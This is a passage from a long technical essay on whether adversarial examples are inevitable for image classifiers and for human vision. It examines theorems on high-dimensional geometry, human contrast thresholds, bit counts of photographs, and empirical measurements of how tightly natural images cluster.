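The 99% is a share of all the pictures that the person would label, each counted once. Nobody comes across pictures in those proportions. Suppose a viewer still recognises the cat in a million-pixel photograph when each of the 3 million colour values is off by a random amount of up to 50 levels out of 256, which makes the picture grainy. There are about 101^3,000,000 such pictures, but only about 21^3,000,000 of them have every value within 10 levels of the original. The grainy versions outnumber the cleaner ones by a factor with about 2 million digits.

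If the viewer can recognise the cat through even heavier noise, those noisier versions outnumber the grainy ones in turn. Nearly all the pictures a viewer would call "cat" are therefore about as degraded as they can be while the cat is still recognisable. Unsurprisingly, a little more damage makes such a picture unrecognisable.

The theorem allows up to 1% of the labelled pictures to be safe. The number of labelled pictures has millions of digits, so that 1% could include every photograph anyone will ever take. A person could therefore be completely robust to any change of 1,630 pixels on all of those photographs without contradicting the theorem. Such robustness is easy to believe for some photographs. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels, or 1,600 in total, could hide a distant bird but not a cat that fills the frame.

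A theorem about photographs has to weight each picture by how often it occurs, as most of the other theorems do. The density bound then matters again, and so does how tightly photographs cluster.

### Small changes that anyone can see

The theorem limits how many pixels change or how far the picture moves, but a change within those limits may still be obvious, like the parachute drawn over a photograph. Dai and Gifford also draw the parachute over random static, and a viewer sees it there too. Line drawings suit the theorem because the number of pixels in a thin line grows with the width of the picture, as the bound does. A circle 500 pixels across and one pixel thick takes about 1,400 pixels, within the limit of 1,630. Dai and Gifford take their result to explain why line drawings work, since a drawing conveys a lot of meaning with very few pixels.

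The theorem does not cover the drawing on static. It guarantees that most labelled pictures have an unlabelled picture nearby, but not that most static has a labelled picture nearby, because it does not apply to a class that fills more than half of the space, as the unlabelled pictures do. The parachute is also a poor example of an attack, because the label changes with the content of the picture and a viewer who answers "parachute" is right. It is therefore an adversarial example under the label-change definition but not under the error-region definition.

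Line drawings do not explain the Euclidean version of the theorem. Turning 1,630 white pixels black moves a picture a Euclidean distance of about 70, four times the guaranteed 17. Within a distance of 17, an attacker can turn only 94 pixels from white to black, and within 3.3, only three. The attacker could instead change every pixel very slightly. Dai and Gifford leave open what kind of change this small could erase a picture's meaning for a person. They mention that people are very sensitive to certain small cues, citing research on why people see faces in toast, but say that a unified understanding is lacking.

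The heavy noise in nearly all labelled pictures suggests an answer. If a viewer can only just make out a parachute in static, making it slightly fainter may hide it. This doesn't apply to a clear photograph, where the parachute would have to be much fainter before it disappeared.

Dai and Gifford conclude that a machine aligned with human vision should not be robust to small changes, because human vision isn't. Their point is sound for changes like the parachute, since a program that kept answering "dog" after someone drew a parachute over the dog would be ignoring something that people see. It does not justify the error of the network that mistook a peacock for a scorpion, because people see no difference between the two pictures. Dai and Gifford note that standard training does not make machines respond to the same small changes as people, and they suggest training machines on the changes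 to which people are sensitive. Since no classifier can withstand every change of a given size, someone has to choose which ones a machine should withstand.

### How small a change the eye can detect

Vision scientists measure visibility with contrast thresholds. The contrast of a pattern is the difference between its brightness and that of a uniform background, divided by the background's brightness. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which people reliably detect the pattern. ModelFest, a joint study of contrast thresholds, defined reliable detection as 84% correct answers. An observer who guesses which of two displays contained the pattern is right 50% of the time.

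Euclidean distance is a reasonable place to start. *A spatial standard observer based on contrast energy*, by Ahumada and Watson, predicts thresholds from a pattern's contrast energy, which is its squared contrast summed over area and time. For a still pattern, that is the squared Euclidean distance from a blank screen, in physical units. The decibel scale starts at one millionth of a square degree of visual angle times a second, and the threshold is set 7 ± 2 decibels above that because people are rarely as sensitive as the vision scientist Horace Barlow. For a patch as wide as the full moon, shown for about a fifth of a second, the predicted threshold is a contrast of about 1% for the patterns people see best. For comparison, a change of one grey level at mid-grey, on an evenly spaced scale of 256 levels, is a contrast of 0.8%.

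The visibility of a pattern depends on how fine it is, as well as on its energy. *Beauty and the beholder* reports that people are on average most sensitive to stripes that repeat about 4 times per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6, and that sensitivity drops sharply for finer stripes. For patterns finer than 5 cycles per degree, Ahumada and Watson give a correction of 1.175f − 4.45 decibels, where f is the number of cycles per degree. Stripes at 20 cycles per degree need 9 times the contrast of the most visible patterns, and stripes at 30 need 35 times. Two changes that are equally hard to see can therefore differ by a factor of 35 in Euclidean distance. With this correction and a few others, the model predicted the average thresholds of 16 observers to within 1 decibel.

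Doubling the viewer's distance from the screen turns 15 cycles per degree into 30, which by the same formula multiplies the contrast needed by 7.6, while the Euclidean distance between the two picture files stays the same. Colour, overall brightness, flicker, the size of the pattern and its distance from the centre of gaze also affect the contrast needed. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) needed all of these in *castleCSF* to fit the data of 18 studies with one formula, and its typical error was still 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5 in contrast.

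All these thresholds are for simple patterns on a plain background, but in a photograph the surroundings can hide a change. Shafahi and colleagues show a picture of an ox in which an attack visibly distorts the smooth sky but can be hidden in the grass.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any pixel distance predicts what people notice. They showed 68 online participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change to the photograph step by step, and stopped when they first noticed a difference. Sen and colleagues kept data only from the 42 who passed all the attention checks. If some pixel distance matched perception, people would notice every kind of change to a given photograph at the same distance. The table gives the median point at which they noticed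 each change. Euclidean distance is on the scale from 0 to 1, and other changes are in levels out of 256.

| Photograph | Measure | Noticed sooner | Noticed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw | Euclidean distance | 4.1, for a pattern computed to fool a network | 17.3, for an equal shift of every value |
| Cat | Largest change to any value | 12 levels, in a square of 101 by 101 pixels | 35 levels, in a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels |
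| Cat | Change to each of 288 red values | 37 levels, around the eyes | 62 levels, at scattered pixels |
| Panda | Change to each of 288 values | 31 levels, in all three colours of 96 pixels | 57.5 levels, in the red of 288 pixels |
| Panda | Largest change to any value | 6 levels, in a square of 101 by 101 pixels | 9.5 levels, across the whole picture |

The cat's eyes rule out Euclidean distance and the versions of it that use another power in place of the square. When 288 values all change by the same amount, each of these distances depends only on that amount and the number 288. None of them reflects where in the picture the values are, which made a large difference to the viewers.

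The panda result is odder, because people noticed the change to the whole picture later than the change to the square, even though the first change includes the second. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made that change easier to notice. They also tried three other measures of similarity, including one based on a network's internal response to the picture, and all of them failed. Using the third power instead of the second came closest, but still left a lot of variation.

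For colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels at 8 bits, Dai and Gifford's Euclidean formula gives a guaranteed size of 7.3. On the macaw, half of the participants had noticed the pattern computed against a network by the time it reached 4.1, while half had still not noticed the shift of every value at 17.3. A change of the guaranteed size could therefore be plain to see or invisible, depending on its direction, which the theorem does not specify. This comparison is rough because the participants were looking at clean photographs, whereas the theorem is mostly about pictures full of noise, in which changes would be harder to see.

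Other comparisons support this. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) describes a test in which 36 people rated pairs of pictures side by side. The average rating was better than "perceptible but not annoying" when no value had changed by more than 8 levels, and close to "annoying" at 16 and 32 levels. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift or rotation of a picture is almost invisible but can be a very large change by any pixel distance. Static is the extreme case, since moving it one pixel to the right takes it about as far from the original as a new picture of static would be.

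A small pixel change can also alter what a person sees. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) gives an example in which changing one pixel turns a 6 into a 5 for a human reader, although the Euclidean change is less than 1%. So we can't judge from the pixel distance, large or small, whether a person will see the change.

### A chain of pictures that look alike

Suppose we measure change by what a viewer can see instead of by pixel distance, and call a change small only if the same viewer cannot tell the changed picture from the original. Dai and Gifford's theorem then no longer guarantees anything, but a simpler argument still provides a guarantee.

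A viewer labels a photograph "panda" and leaves a picture of static unlabelled. Changing one colour value of one pixel by one level at a time turns the photograph into the static, in at most 765 million steps for colour pictures of 1000 by 1000 pixels. Nobody can see a single step. In Sen and colleagues' much smaller pictures, many participants failed to notice a change of 128 levels in a single red value. The viewer gives exactly one answer for each picture in the chain. Since the first answer is "panda" and the last is not, somewhere in the chain a picture labelled "panda" sits next to one that is not. The viewer cannot tell these two pictures apart but has answered differently for each.

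The argument assumes nothing about dimension, error rates or the distribution of pictures. It applies to every viewer who doesn't give all pictures the same label, and it also gives a way to find the pair. An experimenter shows the viewer the picture in the middle of the chain, keeps the half whose two ends received different labels, and repeats. Thirty questions are enough to narrow 765 million steps down to one.

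A slow fade from the photograph to static makes a much shorter chain. If the fade takes 255 steps, no value has to change by more than one level per step, and the experimenter can find the pair with eight questions. These steps are probably invisible too. When Sen and colleagues moved every value in the panda by one level per step, half of the participants had noticed nothing after nine steps. Changing every value in a picture of that size by one level moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.0, about half the distance at which the typical participant noticed even the computed pattern on the macaw. If a viewer did notice a single step, the experimenter could divide it into smaller ones.

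A person may give different answers to two pictures that look the same to them, perhaps because their answers vary by chance from one showing to the next, or because the brain registers differences too slight for them to report. Patterns weaker than a threshold set at 84% correct can still have an effect. A perfectly consistent viewer would have to give the same label to two pictures that sent the brain exactly the same signals. But the two ends of the chain look nothing like each other, so the signals must differ a little at some steps, and a consistent viewer's label changes at one of them.

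Elsayed and colleagues' remark that nobody could make an invisible adversarial example for a human therefore needs qualifying. Under the label-change definition, there must be pairs of images that a viewer cannot tell apart but labels differently, because the viewer puts sharp labels on a gradual change. Likewise, on a thermometer that shows whole degrees, an immeasurably small rise in temperature will at some point change the reading.

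The pair may be far from the photograph. If the viewer can still see the panda when the picture is half photograph and half static, the search must end at a later step, where the picture looks very different from the photograph. The last invisible change then removes a panda that the viewer could barely make out.

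## How tightly natural images cluster

Photographs fill almost none of the space of possible pictures, so a theorem about the pictures people see has to account for where those pictures lie in that space. The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does this with a density bound, U, which is 1 for static and rises as the pictures of a class cluster more tightly. The theorem's guarantee weakens as U rises.

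### Why similar neighbours raise U

In one class of greyscale pictures, 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel is within 10 levels of the one before it and everything else is random. The first pixel can have any of 256 values, but each later one has at most 21. Each later pixel therefore multiplies the density of the pictures relative to static by at least 12.2, so over 10,000 pixels U has more than 10,000 digits.

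Shafahi and colleagues list a very large U first among the ways to escape their theorem. They note that neighbouring pixels nearly always match in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so U is large and the digits may be relatively safe from adversarial examples. Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other in much the same way, because most of a scene consists of surfaces that change gradually.

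Real pictures might even lie on a thin surface inside the cube that has no volume, which would make U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the class some volume, and one can then look for adversarial examples near the noisy pictures. That works in principle, but with noise of up to 10 levels either way, U can still be as high as 12.2 to the power n, where n is the number of values in a picture.

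To separate the effect of U from that of dimension, Shafahi and colleagues compared two sets of pictures with almost the same number of values. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values each, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 have 3,072. Both sets have ten classes. The networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the photographs. Neighbouring pixels are less correlated in CIFAR-10, so U should be lower and the limit on every classifier's robustness tighter.

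The comparison is only suggestive, because digits and photographs differ in many ways besides U. Shafahi and colleagues also judged the difference in U from the kind of images involved and did not calculate it. The networks' weakness could also come partly from their training, as it did when ordinary training made networks easier to fool on enlarged digits than on small ones.

### Counting the bits in a photograph

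Density models provide a way to estimate U for real photographs. A density model assigns a probability to every possible picture, and its score is the average number of bits it needs to encode each value. A value with 256 levels takes 8 bits to write down. Static needs all 8 bits, but photographs need fewer because a good model can partly predict each value from the others.

If a model needs b bits per value on average, it gives a typical photograph with n values a probability of about 2^(−bn). If all pictures were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^(−8n). The density at photographs is therefore 2^((8 − b)n) times the uniform density on geometric average, and U, the highest density, is at least as large. An imperfect model can only underestimate this factor, because no model can use fewer bits on average than the true distribution requires. Sorting the photographs into classes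 does not lower the factor, because knowing a picture's class cannot make it harder to predict on average.

What follows is arithmetic and not a published result. In the cube theorem, the share of safe pictures is at most U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε), which limits nothing until it falls below 1. With the U above, and ignoring the slowly changing factor 2πε, that happens only when ε exceeds

√((8 − b) · ln 2 / π)

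times the diameter of the cube, which is √n.

| Bits per value (b) | Smallest change with any guarantee, as a share of the diameter |
|---|---|
| 7.9 | 15% |
| 7 | 47% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 3.36 | 101% |
| 3 | 105% |

At 3 bits per value, the theorem guarantees an adversarial example only at a distance greater than that between any two pictures, so the guarantee is empty. Even a guarantee at half the maximum distance between pictures would not be useful, because every picture lies within that distance of plain mid-grey, and an attacker allowed that much change can erase the picture. For the theorem to guarantee anything at a smaller distance, images would need at least 6.9 bits per value, which is close to static.

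The figure of 3.36 bits per value is the score a public benchmark table gives to the model in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025). Guth and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and also trained it on how probability changes with the amount of noise. They describe its score as comparable to the best available. Two networks trained on separate sets of photographs gave nearly identical probabilities, so the model had not simply memorised its examples.

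These photographs have 12,288 values each, so U has more than 17,000 digits. The theorem's guarantee begins at a distance of about 112, which is beyond the cube's diameter of about 111. In the enlarged MNIST digits, each block of four identical pixels needs at most 8 bits, or 2 bits per value, and this alone moves the start of the guarantee to 115% of the diameter. The cube theorem's bound is therefore empty for the digits, whatever made CIFAR-10 harder to defend than the digits.

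Guth and colleagues also found that the probability of a photograph varies greatly with its content. Since U depends on the densest pictures, a few very simple ones could make the theorem look weaker than it is for the rest. But even if the proof were applied only to the busier pictures, and these took 6 bits per value, the guarantee for them would begin at 66% of the diameter, which is still more than it takes to turn any picture grey.

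A large U does not show that photographs are safe from adversarial examples, just as it did not for the static that lost its darkest shades. The 2018 theorem about concentrated spaces requires only that every set of moderate size lies close to nearly all the data, with no bound on density. Guth and colleagues present the variation in probability as evidence against concentration of measure, because in a concentrated space any quantity that changes slowly from picture to picture is nearly constant. But adding a little noise to a picture can change its probability steeply, so the variation is weak evidence against concentration.

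### Measuring concentration from samples

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) developed a more direct test. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of pictures wrong. Its errors could be any set containing 5% of pictures, and the best case is the set that grows least when every picture within ε of it is added. The share of pictures in that enlarged set is the lowest share that can be wrong or within ε of an error, for any classifier with that error rate. Adversarial examples are inevitable if even this set grows to cover nearly all pictures, but not if it hardly grows.

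There are too many possible sets to try them all, and researchers have only a sample of pictures. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore searched among sets of a simple form. When the limit was on how far each pixel value could shift, they drew boxes around dense clusters of pictures and counted everything outside the boxes as an error. For Euclidean distance, they built the error set from balls. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of boxes or balls and the number of pictures grow together. Their practical search takes shortcuts, and they checked each set it found on pictures the search had not used.

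On CIFAR-10, they found a set containing 5.9% of the pictures that grew to 18.1% when every value could change by up to 8 levels. They compared this with an adversarially trained network, then among the most robust, that misclassified 12.7% of unaltered pictures and 53% of attacked ones. A set close in size to the network's errors on unaltered pictures, 14.2%, grew only to 29.2%, so concentration could not account for the rest of the network's weakness. On MNIST, the network's error under attack was 10.7%, compared with 8.3% for the best set, which suggested that the network was close to the limit. Shafahi and colleagues had also suspected this of their adversarially trained digit networks.

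The near match on MNIST came from a loose estimate. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among flat cuts, treating everything on one side of a cut as an error. They first tested the method on random points from a normal distribution in 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known. A set with 5% of the points should grow to 25.95%. The flat cuts gave 26.4%, while the boxes gave 89.8%.

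In the table below, the error set had to contain at least 1% of the pictures for MNIST and at least 5% for the other datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The last two columns give the share of pictures in the widened set.

| Pictures | Largest change to any value | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Flat cuts (Prescott and colleagues) |
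|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 of the range | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 of the range | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 of the range | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 levels | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Both methods examine only some of the possible sets, so apart from sampling error they can overstate the smallest possible growth but not understate it. The widened set contains the original one, so it covers at least 5%. For CIFAR-10 and a change of 8 levels, the true value must therefore lie between 5% and about 6.3%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' weakness on these pictures.

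Average brightness illustrates why photographs behave so differently from static. Suppose a classifier gets the darkest 5% of pictures wrong. In static with 3,072 values, average brightness hardly varies, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 levels, so darkening every value by 8 levels can move almost any picture into the range the classifier gets wrong. Photographs vary much more, from night scenes to snow. If their average brightness had a standard deviation of 30 levels (an invented but plausible figure), the same darkening would raise the share misclassified only from 5% to about 8%. The similarity between neighbouring pixels that makes U so large also lets average brightness vary widely, so errors can lie far from most pictures.

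The pictures in these measurements are at most 32 by 32 pixels, but the result extends to larger photographs if the small pictures are made by averaging blocks of their pixels. Suppose a classifier shrinks a large photograph this way and misclassifies it exactly when the small picture is in the best set. Changing each value of the large photograph by at most 8 levels changes each average by at most 8 levels, so errors can spread no further among the large photographs than among the small pictures. The extra pixels therefore do not force errors closer.

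The measurements show how robust an observer could be on these pictures, but a particular observer may be much less robust. A person who failed only on the darkest photographs would have relatively few pictures close to an error. If the errors were scattered among ordinary photographs, the same error rate could leave many more pictures close to one. Prescott and colleagues note that a classifier with the best set of errors may be impossible to learn. The calculation also assumes that every picture, including the altered ones, has a correct label, as the error-region definition requires.

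### If a smooth process generates images

Fawzi and colleagues assume that natural images come from a generator, a function that turns d independent normal random numbers into a picture. Their theorem depends on how smooth the generator is. In the simplest version, moving the random numbers by a distance r changes the picture by at most L times r. If no label covers more than half of the generated pictures, then at least

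1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(ε/L)²/2)

of them lie within ε of a generated picture with a different label. The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality to the random numbers and then carries the result over to pictures, which is why L appears.

At ε = 2L, the formula gives 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on the size of a picture, meaning its distance from black. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the pictures so that a typical size is about √d. If L is 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of a typical picture's size when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000. Every classifier is therefore vulnerable to small changes when the pictures come from a smooth generator with many independent inputs.

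The bound also gets tighter as the number of labels grows. By the theorem's more general formula, with L = 1 and d = 100, half of all pictures can be moved to a different label by a change of at most 6.7% of their size if there are two equally common labels. The figure falls to 3.6% for ten labels and 2.0% for a thousand. People use thousands of labels, so the bound would be tighter for them than for a ten-class network. Many of the added borders separate things that really are similar, though, which makes the tighter bound less alarming.

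Fawzi and colleagues estimated the smoothness L of two trained generators with d = 100. If the generators had not stretched distances, the theorem would have placed a quarter of the pictures within 1.6% of a different label. But the generators turned some small changes in their inputs into large changes in the picture, so with the estimated L the distance grew to 10% for CIFAR-10 and 36% for SVHN. Fawzi and colleagues think that their estimate of L is conservative and that the true limits may be lower.

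Measurements of concentration also limit how smooth a generator of natural images could be. If a generator has Lipschitz constant L, any set containing 5% of its images must grow by at least a certain amount when it is widened by a given distance, and that minimum shrinks as L increases. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tested a half-space on CIFAR-10, and widening it by a Euclidean distance of 0.98 increased its share of the images only from 5.27% to 6.47%. By the isoperimetric inequality, growth this slow requires L to be at least about 10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This calculation combines the two papers' results and appears in neither.

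With ten equally common labels, the theorem guarantees that half of CIFAR-10 pictures lie within a distance of 0.36L of a different label. With an L of 10 or more, that distance is at least 3.6, however many inputs the generator has. If a typical value is about half of full brightness, a CIFAR-10 picture has a size of about 28, so 3.6 is about 13% of it. Fawzi and colleagues warned that generators with more inputs might lead to very small bounds, but for pictures like these, a bound much below 13% for half of them would contradict the measurements.

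The assumption can also fail if pictures of different classes form disconnected groups. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a generator with a separate function for each class does not count as smooth. Their result also covers generators that only approximate real images, but the bound then grows by the average distance between generated and real pictures. A generator whose output looks convincing could still be far from real photographs in pixel distance, which would make the bound weak.

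The theorem also uses the label-change definition. In its main form, the altered picture is one the generator could have produced, so its label may have changed because its content did. The theorem would therefore hold even for a person who labelled every picture correctly.

### What a robust observer would imply about the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if the data crowd into a very small part of the space. They call such data "concentrated", but this is different from concentration of measure. Pictures of static, for example, have strong concentration of measure but don't crowd together at all.

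The proof assumes that the pictures lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a classifier resists all changes up to size ε on a share 1 − δ of the pictures, it does so on at least that share of some class, say "cat". Removing a layer of thickness ε from the surface of the region labelled "cat" leaves a core that contains all the cat pictures that resist these changes, so the core holds at least 1 − δ of the class. But the core has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01.

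This is less informative than it looks, because the proof also removes a layer of the region where it meets the ball's surface, even though no other label lies beyond that surface. Pal and colleagues therefore assume that the data stay at least 0.1 from the surface and that ε is at most 0.1. Such data fit into a ball of radius 0.9, which has only 0.9ⁿ of the original ball's volume, whether or not a robust classifier exists. If a label covers a sizeable part of the ball, their conclusion follows from this assumption alone. The theorem adds something only when the label's region is extremely small.

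The cube theorem supports a similar inference without this difficulty. If 99% of the pictures in a class are safe against a change of Euclidean length 10, and their label covers at most half of the cube, then U must be at least 10¹³⁸. For photographs with a million values, at 3.36 bits per value, U is far above this minimum, with about 1.4 million digits.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small volume and well separated from the others. Concentration alone isn't enough, because cat and dog pictures could occupy the same small volume. When the classes are separated, a classifier can label every point within ε of the cat pictures "cat", and do the same for each other class. In their example, one class is packed around a single point on a sphere and the other is spread evenly over the rest. A single flat cut separates the two classes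 robustly. The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't guarantee adversarial examples here, because the density of the packed class is infinite at its centre.

Pal and colleagues motivate their work with the claim that people are very good, though imperfect, at resisting small Euclidean changes to natural images. Because this appears to conflict with the theorems, they conclude that natural images must be crowded together. Their logic is sound. Fawzi and colleagues argue the same way about smooth generators, but they call the robustness of human vision a premise and note that many other works assume it implicitly.

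The inference from human robustness to tightly clustered natural images assumes that people have no adversarial examples, at least for small changes, so it cannot settle whether they do. It would be circular to conclude from human robustness that natural images cluster tightly, and then use that clustering to dismiss the theorems as a reason to doubt human robustness. The assumption is also open to doubt. As evidence that human robustness is imperfect, Pal and colleagues cite a study by Elsayed and colleagues of adversarial examples for people with limited time. The assumption also needs to specify the size of the change. A person might resist every change of size 1 and fail at size 5, and each of those facts would put a different limit on the data.

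Pal and colleagues also argue from human vision that the analysis based on concentration is too pessimistic. People make some errors, which by the theorem should spread, yet they seem very robust. But how far errors spread depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, Prescott and colleagues found that an observer who is wrong about 5% of pictures could be vulnerable on as few as 6.3% for changes of up to 8 levels, so a fallible but robust person would be consistent with the theorem. Pal and colleagues have a better point about ambiguous pictures, such as a badly written 5 that could pass for a 6, because their analysis drops the earlier assumption that every picture has one correct label.

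Some of the evidence that natural images are clustered requires no human observers, including the bit counts of photographs and the searches for slowly growing error sets, which use no labels. Pal and colleagues also cite programs whose robustness other researchers have proved. One method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the winning label, no Euclidean change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the vote. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, that distance is 1.16. If such a program is accurate and certified at a given distance, the data must allow a robust classifier at that distance.

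This evidence removes the main reason for thinking that the distribution of natural images forces people to have adversarial examples. A person could still be far less robust than the images allow, as the trained networks were. On CIFAR-10, attacks limited to 8 levels raised the cited network's error rate from 12.7% to 53%, even though it had been trained to resist them.

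## How many images a person would accept as a cat

The cube theorem's guarantee for photographs begins so far away partly because the theorem treats any label that covers at most half of all possible pictures as if it covered exactly half. A person's accepted set for "cat" contains every picture that person would call a cat, including pictures no camera will ever take. It is still a minute part of the cube, because nearly all possible pictures look like static. Shafahi and colleagues also give a sharper bound that uses the size of the label's region. The smaller the region, the shorter the distance at which the guarantee begins.

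### Rare photographs and rare answers

Suppose the cat region fills a share f of the cube, so that everything else fills 1 − f. By the cube inequality, a set that fills a share Φ(α) of the cube fills at least Φ(α + √(2π)ε) after being widened by ε, where Φ is again the share of a normal curve below a given point. If the cat region fills half the cube, α is 0. If it fills only a thousandth, α is 3.09, so the rest of the cube has a head start. The share of cat photographs that are safe is at most

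U · (1 − Φ(α + √(2π)ε)),

where U is the density bound.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that in a task with a thousand classes, some label must cover no more than about a thousandth of the cube. For photographs this makes little difference. In small colour pictures with 3,072 values, at 3 bits per value, it moves the start of the guarantee from 105% of the cube's diameter to 103%. A thousandth is a very large share compared with the rarity of photographs, since U has more than 4,600 digits here. The size of the accepted set matters only when that set is rare on the same scale. Both rarities can be measured per value by writing U = e^(un) and f = e^(−an), where n is the number of values in a picture. A large u means photographs of the class are rare among all pictures, and a large a means the observer accepts very few pictures.

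The sharper bound then gives the distance at which the guarantee begins. This calculation is not in the paper, and it drops terms that are negligible when n is large.

1. The share of a normal curve beyond a distant point x is about e^(−x²/2). A region with f = e^(−an) therefore gives α ≈ √(2an).
2. Widening by ε moves the point to √(2an) + √(2π)ε.
3. The bound on the safe share falls below 1 once this point passes √(2un).
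4. Solving for ε and dividing by the cube's diameter, √n, gives a guarantee only for changes larger than (√u − √a)/√π of the diameter.

With 3 bits per value, u is 3.47. If an observer's label covers half the cube, a is practically zero, which gives 105% again. If the observer recognises most cat photographs, a is at most negligibly larger than u, because a set that contains most of them must fill at least about 1/U of the cube.

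An observer at that limit, whose accepted set is only just large enough to hold the cat photographs (f = 1/U), would be very fragile. For images of 3,072 colour values, at least 99% of the photographs would lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.013 of a picture that the observer rejects. Changing a single colour value by about three levels out of 256 moves an image that far.

So the theorem guarantees nearby adversarial examples for an observer who accepts only what looks exactly like a photograph, but it gives no guarantee at any useful distance for one who tolerates heavy distortion. An observer who answers "don't know" to most pictures avoids mislabelling many of them, but this also shrinks the labelled regions and makes it easier to push a cat photograph out of "cat".

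The size of the labelled region also matters when Pal and colleagues infer from a robust classifier that the data are tightly clustered. In their example, 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, so a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust, but its robustness implies almost nothing about the data.

### What tolerance for noise implies

Nobody has measured a for a person, but people's ability to recognise things in noise limits how large it can be. Take one picture that a person calls a cat and add Gaussian noise, which shifts each value by an independent normal random amount with standard deviation σ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In many dimensions, nearly all the noisy versions lie at a distance of about σ√n from the original, and they spread over a volume of about (2πeσ²)^(n/2). If the person still sees a cat in, say, half of them, the accepted set must be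 at least roughly that large. Therefore

a ≤ −½ ln(2πeσ²).

The table combines this limit with u = 3.47. A change's size as a percentage of the diameter equals its root-mean-square size as a percentage of the range from black to white.

| Noise the person tolerates (σ) | σ in levels out of 256 | Largest possible a | Guarantee begins no sooner than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3.19 | 4% of the diameter |
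| 0.04 | 10 | 1.80 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.88 | 52% |
| 0.16 | 41 | 0.41 | 69% |

At σ = 0.1, the guarantee covers only changes larger than an attacker would need to turn any picture plain grey, so it is trivial. At σ = 0.01, it could start at a root-mean-square change of 11 levels, which is more than it took for half of the viewers to notice a difference in the panda photograph.

People appear to tolerate noise well above 0.01. In *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020), noise of 0.04 had little effect on a human observer. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that people's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1% at a noise width of 0.1, though this width is not a standard deviation and so can't be used directly in the formula. For someone who tolerates σ = 0.04, the theorem does not guarantee an adversarial example with a root-mean-square change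 smaller than about 75 levels.

These percentages assume, among other things, that the noise fits between black and white. A white pixel can't become any lighter, and noise that the screen cuts off fills less volume. In *SATBench*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) avoided this by reducing the contrast of their photographs to 20% before adding noise, and found that the reduction by itself had no significant effect on people's accuracy. The same step works here because the calculation needs only one picture that the person accepts as a cat, and that picture can have low contrast. If the reduced picture is centred on mid-grey, its values run from 0.4 to 0.6, which leaves room for four standard deviations of noise at σ = 0.1. The formula must fail before σ reaches 0.24, because at that value it implies that the noisy cats fill the entire cube.

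The noise at each value must also be independent of the noise at the others. Subramanian and colleagues converted their photographs to grey before adding noise, but u = 3.47 comes from a round figure of 3 bits per value for colour photographs, and u may be different for grey ones. The calculation also counts the noisy versions of only one picture, although a person accepts noisy versions of many other cats. If the person recognises nearly all of these versions, the entropy power inequality, a standard result in information theory, raises the 4% for σ = 0.01 to about 8% and leaves the 52% for σ = 0.1 unchanged.

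A large accepted set does not make an observer robust. An observer might accept every picture with no value in the lightest 1% of the range. The accepted set then fills 0.99ⁿ of the cube, so a is only 0.01, and for photographs with u = 3.47 the guarantee begins at 99% of the diameter. Yet an attacker can make this observer reject any picture by turning a single pixel white. The theorem only bounds how far away the nearest rejected picture can be when the accepted set has the best possible shape, and a person's accepted set may have a much worse shape.

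### The pictures that a network accepts

Researchers can directly explore the set of images that a network accepts as a cat. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network gives a certain label with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold and argue that its size is the origin of adversarial examples.

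One way to sample the images that a network labels as, say, "cat" with more than 90% confidence is to start with random static and change it step by step in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in that label. Any pixel value that goes past black or white is set back to that limit. The process stops as soon as confidence passes 90%, then repeats with new static.

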